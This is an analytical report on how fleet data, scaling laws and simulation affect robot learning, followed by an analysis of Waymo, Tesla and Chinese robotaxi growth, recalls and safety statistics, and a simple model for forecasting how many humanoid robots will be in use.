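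information = −log₂ *p*

If a robot succeeds at a task 99.9% of the time, a success provides about 0.0014 bits of information and a failure provides about 10 bits, some 7,000 times as much. These figures cover only the result, not the rest of the recording, but they explain why developers look for failures first.

Fleet size helps most with very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million attempts would happen 24 times a day in this fleet, but only about once in 14 months with a single robot making 2,400 attempts a day. The policy can learn from a failure what to avoid but not what to do, so the developer also needs a correction or a similar attempt that succeeded.

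People or machines must also find the failures. At ten seconds per attempt, labelling 24 million attempts a day would take more than 8,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If a test machine or a sensor on the line flagged the 24,000 failures, eight or nine people could review them. A factory station that already checks every product is therefore a good place to run a data loop.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robot recordings are so similar that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a formula for repeated text in language models also predicted the results of robot training well. In that formula, each repetition is worth *e*^(−1/*R*) times the one before, where *R* measures how slowly the value fades. If *R* is 10, the second pass through a recording is worth about 90% of the first and the third about 82%. At that rate, training on the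 same hour any number of times is never worth more than about 10.5 hours of new data. New recordings of the same job should lose value more slowly because they are not exact copies. Even so, 10,000 robots loading the same tablet tester would learn mostly about loading that tester.

### How much more data has helped so far

Most measurements concern pretraining, which happens before a robot starts work. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that they don't directly describe a robot that keeps learning on the job. They do show whether a larger and more varied dataset produces a better policy.

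Generalist AI trained its GEN-0 models on different amounts of data, up to 270,000 hours of people handling objects, and then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next movements followed a power law:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*ₖ / *D*)^α

Here *L* is the error, *D* is the number of recordings used in pretraining, and *D*ₖ and α are constants for each task. Every doubling of the data lowers the error by the same percentage. Success rates on real robots also rose. However, models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. A company with more data may therefore also need bigger models.

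Xiaomi pretrained four versions of the same model on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data, gave each version the same further training, and tested them on four household tasks in rooms they had not seen. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) varied the amount of real-robot data and tested three types of robot. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) used first-person video of people and tested the policies in simulation.

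| Study | Pretraining data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI, GEN-0 | Up to 270,000 hours | 16 sets of tasks | Prediction error fell as a power law |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | 25 tasks on three types of robot | Success rate rose throughout |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | None to 20,000 hours | Four household tasks on real robots | 26% with none, 53% at 2,500 hours, 75% at 20,000 |
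| *Open-HumanWAM* | None to 10,000 hours | Simulated tasks | 69.5% with none, 71.2% at 100 hours, 80.0% at 10,000 |

More data helped in all four, but the gains per hour shrink quickly. Xiaomi's first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points, and its last 10,000 hours added six. *Open-HumanWAM* fits its results with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

success rate = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *H*

where *H* is the number of hours. The two end points give about 4.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase. If that continued, a 90% success rate would take about 1.9 million hours. A factory usually needs well over 99%, and pretraining alone looks like a slow way to get there.

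Generalist AI found that data quality and diversity mattered more than volume, and *Teach and Grow* reports that adding recordings from new conditions often helps more than adding recordings from the same one. Data from 100 robots in each of 100 different factories should therefore improve a general model more than data from 10,000 robots doing one job, though the latter would be better for making that one job reliable.

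### Tesla's Optimus Academy

Tesla plans to build a fleet of humanoid robots mainly for the data it will produce. Musk told investors in October 2026 that the company needs 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots practising in an "Optimus Academy" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Tesla's cars already collect driving data, but the company has no comparable fleet of humanoids. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said the robots would first learn by watching people and then improve through self-play, in which they try tasks for themselves.

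According to 易, the early training data for Tesla's robots comes from watching factory workers, demonstrations by a dedicated team and internet videos of people handling objects. Tesla intends to send the first robots from its Fremont line to an academy, which would add data from the robots' own successes and failures and from reinforcement learning in simulation.

If each robot ran 20 hours a day, the academy would record 200,000 to 400,000 robot-hours daily. The robots could practise varied tasks, with much less repetition than in a factory job. They would also wear out hands and gears in Tesla's own building, where engineers can examine them. This could speed up hardware redesign.

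The parts alone for 10,000 to 20,000 robots would cost $460 million to $920 million, assuming $46,000 per robot, an estimate for an earlier Optimus built with Chinese suppliers. The robots would also bring in no revenue while practising. Someone or something has to put the objects back after each attempt. If one person could do this for ten robots, 10,000 robots would need 1,000 people on every shift. Tesla could reduce that number by choosing tasks that the robots can undo themselves, such as packing a box and then emptying it.

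The largest fleet in the published experiments had 96 robots. Tesla plans a fleet about a hundred times that size, which is beyond what the experiments tested. The plan is a reasonable bet for a company that already intends to build a million robots a year. But 易 notes that the industry has not yet shown a stable link between how many robots a company builds and how well they work.

### Skills that robots learn in simulation

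Robots can learn some skills without a fleet. Figure 03 learned to climb stairs entirely in simulation, through reinforcement learning on thousands of randomly generated terrains. The learned policy uses the positions of the robot's joints and a three-dimensional model of the ground ahead, which software builds from head-camera images. Figure then ran the same policy on real stairs, in different lighting, with no further training. Before this, climbing stairs required hand-tuned settings and help from an operator.

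Figure cites this as an example of its robots' abilities growing with the size of the fleet, but the skill came from training on simulated staircases, and a few robots would have been enough to test it. The company has not published how often the robot stumbles.

Simulation works well for teaching robots to walk because the ground is usually rigid and the simulator mainly has to get the robot's own weight, joints and motors right. If a foot lands slightly off, the policy can correct the next step. Simulation also works for drones and for robots doing backflips, but it is much less reliable for handling objects. A grasp depends on friction, tiny deformations and exactly where the surfaces touch, all of which are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

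### Recording people instead of robots

Companies can collect handling data without building robots. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, cameras recorded people doing ordinary tasks with handheld grippers in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites. The recordings include the gripper's path, which a robot arm with a similar gripper can learn to follow. A vision-language model labelled all 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks, a job far too large for people.

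Xiaomi still needed robots to adapt the model to real arms. Its second stage of training used about 10,000 hours of data, including more than 7,200 from its own robots. The model then learned four new tasks, such as packing a phone and refilling a printer with paper, from an average of nine hours of data each. It succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5, the model the Siemens team used, although ten trials per task is a small test. The Siemens team had about ten hours of data for its task in Erlangen, so a model with this kind of pretraining might have done better there.

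Generalist AI went further with GEN-1 in April 2026. It pretrained the model on half a million hours of data from devices worn by people, with no robot data, and then used about one hour of robot data for each task. Average success rates were 19% without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. One robot packed phones more than 100 times in a row, and another serviced robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times in a row.

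These results are strong evidence that a company doesn't need thousands of robots to teach packing, folding and sorting. They don't isolate the effect of data, because GEN-1 also had better algorithms, more computing and practice on robots. Generalist AI says some tasks did not reach a 99% success rate, and others would need a higher rate to be useful. At 99%, a robot that packs a phone every 15.5 seconds would fail about once every 26 minutes. Human recordings can get a robot to 99% quickly, but experience from a fleet may be more useful for removing the remaining failures.

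### Goldberg's case for conventional engineering

The roboticist Ken Goldberg thinks data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but doubts it will happen soon. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which companies had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, they would need roughly 100,000 years to collect as much data as the vision-language model was trained on.

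YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but robots cannot easily learn from it because computers cannot accurately recover the three-dimensional movements of fingers and objects from flat images. First-person cameras and handheld grippers avoid part of this problem by recording the movements up close.

The calculation depends heavily on how fast robots collect data. GEN-1's half a million hours already amount to about 57 years of data. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 100,000 years of data in 12 years, and 100,000 robots would take about 14 months. Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models, and GEN-1 performs well on some tasks with far less. But the argument remains strong for a robot meant to do any manual job, because no company has such a fleet yet and repeated work in a few factories would not supply the variety it needs.

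Goldberg therefore recommends first deploying useful robots that combine learning with conventional engineering, such as geometry, motion planning and feedback control. Engineers can test and repair each of these parts separately, and the robots earn money while they collect data. His main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded that makes package-sorting machines. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data, which helped the company develop a machine that stacks packages.

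Ambi's record also shows the limits of data from a single job. The figures work out to about one package every seven seconds. Goldberg says the machines still drop a package a few times an hour. At that pace, three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%. That is good enough for sorting packages when a person is available to help, but many production lines would stop too often at that rate.

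His argument applies best to jobs where engineers can describe much of the task in advance, such as moving a known part between known places. Conventional methods help less with crumpled bags and tangled cables.

### Touch and precision

Rodney Brooks objects that more data will not help if it is the wrong kind. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticises Figure and Tesla for trying to teach robots to use their hands from videos of people. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. They detect pressure, stretching and the slight vibration of an object beginning to slip, none of which a camera records.

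He cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match and took four times as long, although she could see and still feel with the rest of her hand.

Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people already had good ways to record them and prepare them for a computer. For example, engineers have long known which parts of a sound signal carry speech. There is no comparable way to record, store and replay touch. He predicted that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

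Recent results weaken the broadest form of Brooks's argument. Robots running π0.5, which receives no touch signals, have lit a candle with a match, and GEN-1 packs phones and folds boxes. People wearing recording devices can feel what they handle, so their movements reflect touch even if the devices don't record it. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids.

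But his objection holds for some factory work. For example, more video would not show whether a hidden connector had clicked into place.

Something similar happens with very precise work. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 policies in simulation to measure how many demonstrations a robot needs as the tolerance gets tighter. In one task, the robot had to put a square peg into a hole. The number of demonstrations *N* followed

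log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *P* is the clearance between peg and hole, *m* and *n* are constants for a given success rate, and *c* is the tightest clearance the system can approach. For this robot *c* was 2.35 millimetres. As *P* gets close to *c*, the fraction becomes enormous and so does the amount of data. With logarithms to base 2, which match the published constants, the formula gives these numbers:

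| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | For 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations far beyond the data that Xu and colleagues used. The 10,000-robot fleet, making 24 million attempts a day, could reach even 28 million in little more than a day. But the formula gives no sufficient number of demonstrations for clearances of 2.35 millimetres or less, and car assembly often needs clearances of 0.05 millimetres.

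The limit depends on the whole system and can change. Xu and colleagues lowered it by adding a wrist camera and using better demonstrations. Conventional robots insert parts with springy wrists and fixtures, which need no training data. For assembly with tight tolerances, a robot maker may therefore gain more from a better sensor than from a larger fleet.

Sensors such as those in AgiBot's new hand could let a fleet record some of the touch data Brooks says is missing. But a company first has to redesign its robots' hands, build them in volume and keep them working.

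## What limits the spread of robotaxis

A robotaxi carries paying passengers without a human driver. Unlike most humanoids, robotaxis already do their job in many cities, so they show what can slow a machine's spread once it works. The largest American operator, Waymo, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and gives about half a million paid rides a week, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

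### How safe the cars are

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance.

The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault. The company counts its own from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

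| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The figure for serious crashes is less precise because it compares about three crashes with an expected 58, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths are too rare to measure separately over 271 million miles, since Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles.

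The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco. Waymo's rates in the two cities were fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86. Its cars do best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind. Waymo's cars had 88 of these, about half the expected number.

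The comparison has other limits. The human rate covers only surface streets, the cities get little snow, and Waymo does not adjust for the time of day. The human drivers also include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data others need to repeat it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data is much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. This is a reason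 to doubt the exact percentage, but since two analyses found reductions this large, the cars are unlikely to be more dangerous than human drivers on city streets.

### Why Waymo left the freeways

Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides nationwide. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and it has set no date for a decision, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California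 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

Waymo paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise a zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, but its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

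Waymo issued two recalls that month, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had fixed this problem with new software before it filed the recall. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

An earlier recall shows how one software update can give a whole fleet of robotaxis the same fault, and how another can fix it. Human drivers would not all pick up the same bad habit at once. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. With this software, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its stop sign was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. Waymo sent a correction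 to all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

When Waymo has no fix ready for a fault, it limits where or when its cars drive. After a recall over flooded roads, for example, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA (2026). Such faults slow growth even if nobody gets hurt, because they shrink the area or the hours in which the cars can earn money.

### How fast the fleet is growing

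Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it had just borrowed, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan. Growing fivefold in 14 months requires a doubling time of

14 / log₂ 5 ≈ 6 months.

Recall filings give a fairly good record of how Waymo's fleet has grown, because Waymo has to state how many cars each fault affects. The first is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers cars running software from before November 2024. The June 2026 count comes from NHTSA (2026) and leaves out cars with Waymo's newest equipment.

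| Date | Cars |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,212 |
| November 2025 | 3,067 |
| June 2026 | 3,871, older equipment only |
| November 2026 | 4,488 |
| Reported plan, end of 2026 | 8,000 |
| Reported plan, end of 2027 | 20,000 |

Waymo's fleet grew to about two and a half times its size in the first year (a doubling time of nine months), but by only 46% in the second (a doubling time of 22 months). Waymo added about 120 cars a month in the second year and would need to add nearly 1,200 a month to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The target for the end of 2026 looks unachievable because it would require another 3,500 cars in about six weeks.

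Money for the cars is probably not the obstacle. If Waymo spent the whole $5 billion on 16,000 vehicles, it could pay more than $300,000 for each.

Waymo's half a million rides a week from 4,000 cars work out to about 18 rides per car per day, down from 24 in spring 2025, when it had about 1,500 cars and provided 250,000 rides a week. Some of the newer cars may still have been in testing, and others went to cities where few people yet had access. Vehicle supply therefore can't have been the only limit, because a company short only of cars would use each one at least as much as before.

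### Cars, sensors and computers

Waymo adds sensors and computers to cars built by other companies, at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, that it runs with the car-parts maker Magna. Most of its fleet consists of Jaguar I-Pace electric cars, which Jaguar stopped making around the end of 2024. In May 2025 Waymo said it would equip about 2,000 more, on top of the 1,500 it had in service, for a total of about 3,500. The June 2026 recall covered 3,871 cars, so Waymo had probably used most of its remaining Jaguars by then, which would help explain the slow second year.

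The Ojai, an electric van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, gives Waymo a vehicle that is still in production. It joined Waymo's Jaguars in Los Angeles in August 2026 (Garcia, 2026, *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles*). Zeekr designed the van to carry passengers, with sliding doors and a flat floor.

The van also needs less equipment. When Waymo introduced this sixth generation of its system, it listed 13 cameras, four lidars (which measure distance with laser light) and six radars. The Jaguars carry 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. Fewer sensors cost less and take less time to mount, wire and align, so the same plant can finish more vehicles. Larger orders should lower the price further. If the cost of the equipment fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, as in the Wright's law example for humanoids, growth from 4,000 sets to 20,000 would cut that cost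 by about 40%. Waymo has not published what an equipped Ojai costs.

The Mesa plant would have to equip about 55 vehicles every working day to meet the 2027 target. Waymo says the plant can eventually equip tens of thousands a year, which would be enough if it reaches that rate.

Waymo has also arranged for Hyundai to supply it with Ioniq 5 robotaxis. Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of them, according to Stumpf, but in July 2026 Waymo was only starting to test the cars in autonomous mode, with an employee on board.

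### Depots and remote staff

Robotaxis need places to charge and people to clean them. Waymo's cars in its five longest-running areas drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, based on the difference between the company's March and June totals. With about 3,100 cars in those areas, each averaged roughly 180 miles a day. At 0.45 kilowatt-hours a mile, a car uses about 81 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly the full battery of a Jaguar I-Pace, so it has to charge about once a day.

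A Waymo fleet of 20,000 cars would use about 1.6 million kilowatt-hours a day. It would need about 2,700 chargers if each delivered 50 kilowatts and was busy half the time. Each depot also needs land close to passengers and a large electricity connection, which can take a utility a year or more to provide, so new depots may take longer to build than new cars.

When a robotaxi's software can't determine what to do, it can request help from a remote worker, who looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. The software keeps control of the driving. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At the supervisor's wage in the Digit example, that would cost about 71 cents per car per hour, compared with $3.05 per robot for Digit. At the same ratio, 20,000 cars would need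 about 470 workers on duty, which is unlikely to stop the expansion.

Many cars can need human help at the same moment. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out the traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop, but many first sent a request for a person to confirm. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked streets until Waymo suspended the service. A robotaxi company has to hire enough staff for such peaks or make its cars less dependent on human confirmation.

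### Opening a new city

Waymo first maps a city and drives there with an employee behind the wheel. It then carries its own staff with no one behind the wheel, next invites people from a waiting list, and finally opens the service to everyone. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo took about six months, from February to August 2026, to go from inviting people on the waiting list to serving everyone. By then it had carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston.

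The early steps can go faster. On 8 July 2026 Waymo said it would soon start driverless trips for employees in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and on 1 September it opened service in all three to paying passengers. A company can also prepare several cities at once, so mapping and testing slow the overall expansion less than they slow any one city. Snow may slow expansion in northern cities.

A new city can't take many robotaxis at first. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's list of Waymo's fleets and service areas. Part of that list appears here, with cars per square mile added.

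| Area | Cars | Square miles | Cars per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 | 3.6 |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 | 7.5 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 | 1.4 |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 | 2.0 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Denver | Dozens | 60 | Under 2 |

The 14 areas on the list total about 1,590 square miles. If Waymo ran as many cars per square mile in all of them as it does in Los Angeles, it would have about 12,000 cars. To use 20,000, it would have to enlarge the areas, open in more cities or attract more passengers per square mile than it does in Los Angeles.

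### Permits and trade rules

American states, not the federal government, mostly decide who may operate a robotaxi service. California requires one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a human driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge fares. It can also suspend these permits quickly. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had withheld part of the video, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo's freeway ban is far milder, but it shows that an operator can face restrictions over one recurring fault even if its average safety record is good.

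Trade rules affect Waymo's Ojai van because Zeekr builds it in China. The United States imposed a 100% tariff on Chinese-built electric cars in 2024, so a van with an import value of $40,000 would cost $80,000 before Waymo added any sensors. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned Chinese software for automated driving and vehicle communication starting in model year 2027, and Chinese communication hardware starting in model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese control also cannot sell connected cars in the United States starting in model year 2027.

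Waymo says that Zeekr supplies the van without such systems and that it installs its own in Arizona. Waymo's supply of vans depends on regulators continuing to accept this arrangement. Hyundai can build the Ioniq 5 in Georgia, which avoids the tariff and most of the political risk. Potter's article also links to news of a Toyota fleet planned for 2027.

### How large a fleet of 20,000 would be

At 18 rides per car per day, 20,000 robotaxis would give about 360,000 rides a day. Lyft, the smaller of the two big American ride-hailing companies, gave about 2.7 million a day in the third quarter of 2025. With that many cars, Waymo would be a serious competitor, giving about an eighth as many rides as Lyft.

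Robotaxi fleets are already noticeable in individual cities. San Francisco's transport authority estimated in 2017 that about 5,700 ride-hailing cars were on the city's streets at peak times on a typical weekday. Waymo's 1,200 cars serve a much wider area, but they can work most of the day and night, while many human drivers work only a few hours. Los Angeles has traditionally licensed about 2,300 taxis, and Waymo has more than 900 cars there. The planned national fleet would still be small compared with the more than 90,000 taxis and app-based cars in New York, which isn't on Bloomberg's list of Waymo cities.

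### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla started paid robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, using ordinary Model Y cars with an employee in the front seat. It began removing the employees from some cars in January 2026. Its Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, has carried paying passengers in Austin since 3 September. Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that all the Cybercabs built so far go into Tesla's own fleet.

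By 26 November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, 285 of them on a single day. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged only 518 of these on the road. The number in service is probably between the two, since a registered car may not carry passengers yet and riders may miss some that do. Even so, 1,107 cars is about as many as Waymo added in nine months at its recent pace.

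Tesla has much less evidence than Waymo that its cars are safe without supervision. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Tesla's cars had driven a million miles without supervision by September. Waymo reported in early 2026 that its cars were already driving over 4 million miles a week. Even if Tesla's million miles had included no injury crashes, the true rate could still be as high as three per million miles, by the same rule that applies to a robot's acceptance test. The human rate in Austin is 3.25 per million miles.

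Tesla also plans to sell the Cybercab to the public and opened invitation-only orders in November at $29,990. The car has no steering wheel, so an owner will need software to move it when it gets stuck. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Tesla's staff now move stuck cars remotely, and that the software to let owners do so is unfinished.

### Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide

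Three Chinese companies also run large driverless services. Their figures here date from October and November 2025, and all three were growing fast.

| Company | Robotaxis | Rides |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | Over 1,000 | Over 250,000 driverless rides a week at its peak |
| Pony.ai | 961, with over 3,000 planned for the end of 2026 | 23 per car per day in Guangzhou |
| WeRide | About 750 | Not comparable |

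Baidu had therefore reached the weekly total that Waymo reported half a year earlier. American rules on software shut these companies out of the United States, and they have expanded to the Middle East and elsewhere instead. WeRide, for example, runs a driverless service in Abu Dhabi.

Baidu's robotaxis are much cheaper than Waymo's Jaguars. Baidu put the price of its RT6, a purpose-built electric car with lidar, at about $28,000 in 2024. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2021 that a Jaguar with Waymo's self-driving equipment cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which sold for well over $100,000.

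### Data, cost and manufacturing skill

Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software while watching the road themselves, and Tesla can collect recordings from millions of cars. Waymo had only a few hundred cars when it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla took about five years longer, despite having far more data. The companies' technology also differs, since Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. But it is good evidence that a huge fleet can't by itself make up for other choices, which is relevant to humanoid makers who plan to build thousands of robots for their data.

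A fleet is more clearly useful for finding rare faults. Waymo's cars exposed the problem with construction zones in spring and again in autumn, when it occurred 11 times in 40 days. The company still had no remedy at the end of November, so it had trouble correcting the fault rather than finding examples of it.

How much a cheaper car helps a robotaxi company depends on its fares. A car that completes 18 rides a day for five years completes about 33,000 in total. Each ride then has to cover about $4.60 of the purchase price if the car costs $150,000, or about 90 cents if it costs $30,000. Waymo's average fare was around $20 in a 2025 price comparison by the app company Obi, so Waymo could cover the higher cost, but it would have less left for depots and staff.

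In Guangzhou, a robotaxi business would not be viable with expensive cars. Pony.ai reported average revenue of 299 yuan (about $42) per car per day, or less than $2 a ride. A $150,000 car used for five years costs $82 a day before electricity. Chinese operators had to make their cars cheap to survive at home, which should help them in every foreign market where they are allowed to operate.

Tesla's manufacturing skill did little for its robotaxi business while its software needed a human supervisor. It built about 1.65 million cars in 2025 but ran only a small robotaxi service. Now that some of its cars drive without supervision, its ability to build a thousand of them in a few months is an advantage, and Waymo could lose its lead in fleet size if Tesla's safety record holds up. Waymo is responding by buying cars from Hyundai, which is also an experienced manufacturer, but humanoid makers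 can't yet buy robots from a comparable supplier.

### What earlier forecasts got wrong

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012: Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expects ordinary people to ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened such rides to the public in one area in 2020 |
| 2016: Lyft's president John Zimmer expects most Lyft rides to be in autonomous cars within five years | Almost none were in 2021 |
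| 2018: Waymo and Jaguar plan up to 20,000 I-Paces in two years, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars and 71,000 rides a day in October 2026 |
| 2019: Elon Musk expects over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first paid rides came in 2025, with an employee on board |
| 2025: eWeek expects a million Waymo rides a week by early 2026 | About half a million in October 2026 |

Brin, Zimmer and Musk mainly misjudged when the software would drive safely without help. Musk assumed that a software update would turn cars already on the road into robotaxis, so he expected that building a fleet would take no time.

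Unlike earlier forecasts, the most recent one failed even though the cars already worked. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and extrapolated that growth. Rides had been doubling every five months, and at that rate would have reached a million by early 2026, but the next doubling took about 18 months.

The 2018 plan called for the same fleet size as the plan reported in 2026, and assumed 50 trips per car per day, nearly three times what Waymo's cars now average. The new plan is more credible because the cars work and passengers already pay to ride in them. But Waymo would have to add cars at ten times the previous year's rate, which it has never done, while its newest vehicles are still entering service and its cars are barred from California's freeways.

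## Forecasting when robots become widespread

Most of the failed robotaxi forecasts gave too early a date for working software, and one failed because growth slowed after the cars worked. Forecasts for factory robots can go wrong in both ways. A short calculation shows how much each assumption matters.

### A model of the robot stock

The number of working robots depends on how many survive from the year before and how many new ones arrive:

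*N*(this year) = (1 − *w*) × *N*(last year) + *P*

*N* is the number of working robots at the end of the year, *w* is the share that wears out during the year, and *P* is the year's output. The useful work they do, counted in full-time workers, is

*W* = *N* × *r* × *u*

where *r* is the robot's pace relative to a person's and *u* is its uptime, meaning its working hours in a year divided by a worker's 2,000. A robot that works at half a person's pace for 4,000 hours does the work of 0.5 × 2 = 1 person.

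"Widespread" is best defined as a share of physical work, because shipment figures count a robot that dances for an audience the same as one that loads a machine. Billions of people do physical jobs, and if the number is 2 billion, 1% of the work is what 20 million full-time workers do. For manufacturing alone, IFR's figures of 5 million robots and 152 robots per 10,000 employees imply about 330 million employees, so 1% is the work of 3.3 million.

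Humanoids do almost none of this work yet. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of just over 50,000 in 2026, which would bring the two-year total to about 66,000. In the first half of the year, 18% of shipments went to factories and warehouses. If the same share of all 66,000 went there, and those robots worked one shift a day at half a person's pace, they would do the work of about 6,000 people, or 0.002% of the manufacturing workforce.

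Suppose output starts at 50,000 in 2026. Reaching 10 million a year means growing 200-fold, which takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Years to reach 10 million a year | Approximate date | Robots in use by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.8 | Spring 2030 | 12.5 million |
| 9 months | 5.7 | Early 2032 | 14.6 million |
| 12 months | 7.6 | Early 2034 | 16.7 million |

The last column assumes that a fifth of the robots wear out each year. With yearly doubling, for example, the stock is 10 million new robots plus 4 million surviving from the year before, 1.6 million from the year before that, and so on. While output grows this fast, most robots are new, so their working life has little effect on the stock, but it matters much more once growth stops. With output steady at 10 million a year, the stock would level off at 50 million if a fifth wore out each year and at 30 million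 if a third did.

Even 16.7 million robots, working two shifts at half a person's pace, would do only about 0.8% of the world's physical work. Doubling their pace would raise that share as much as doubling their number.

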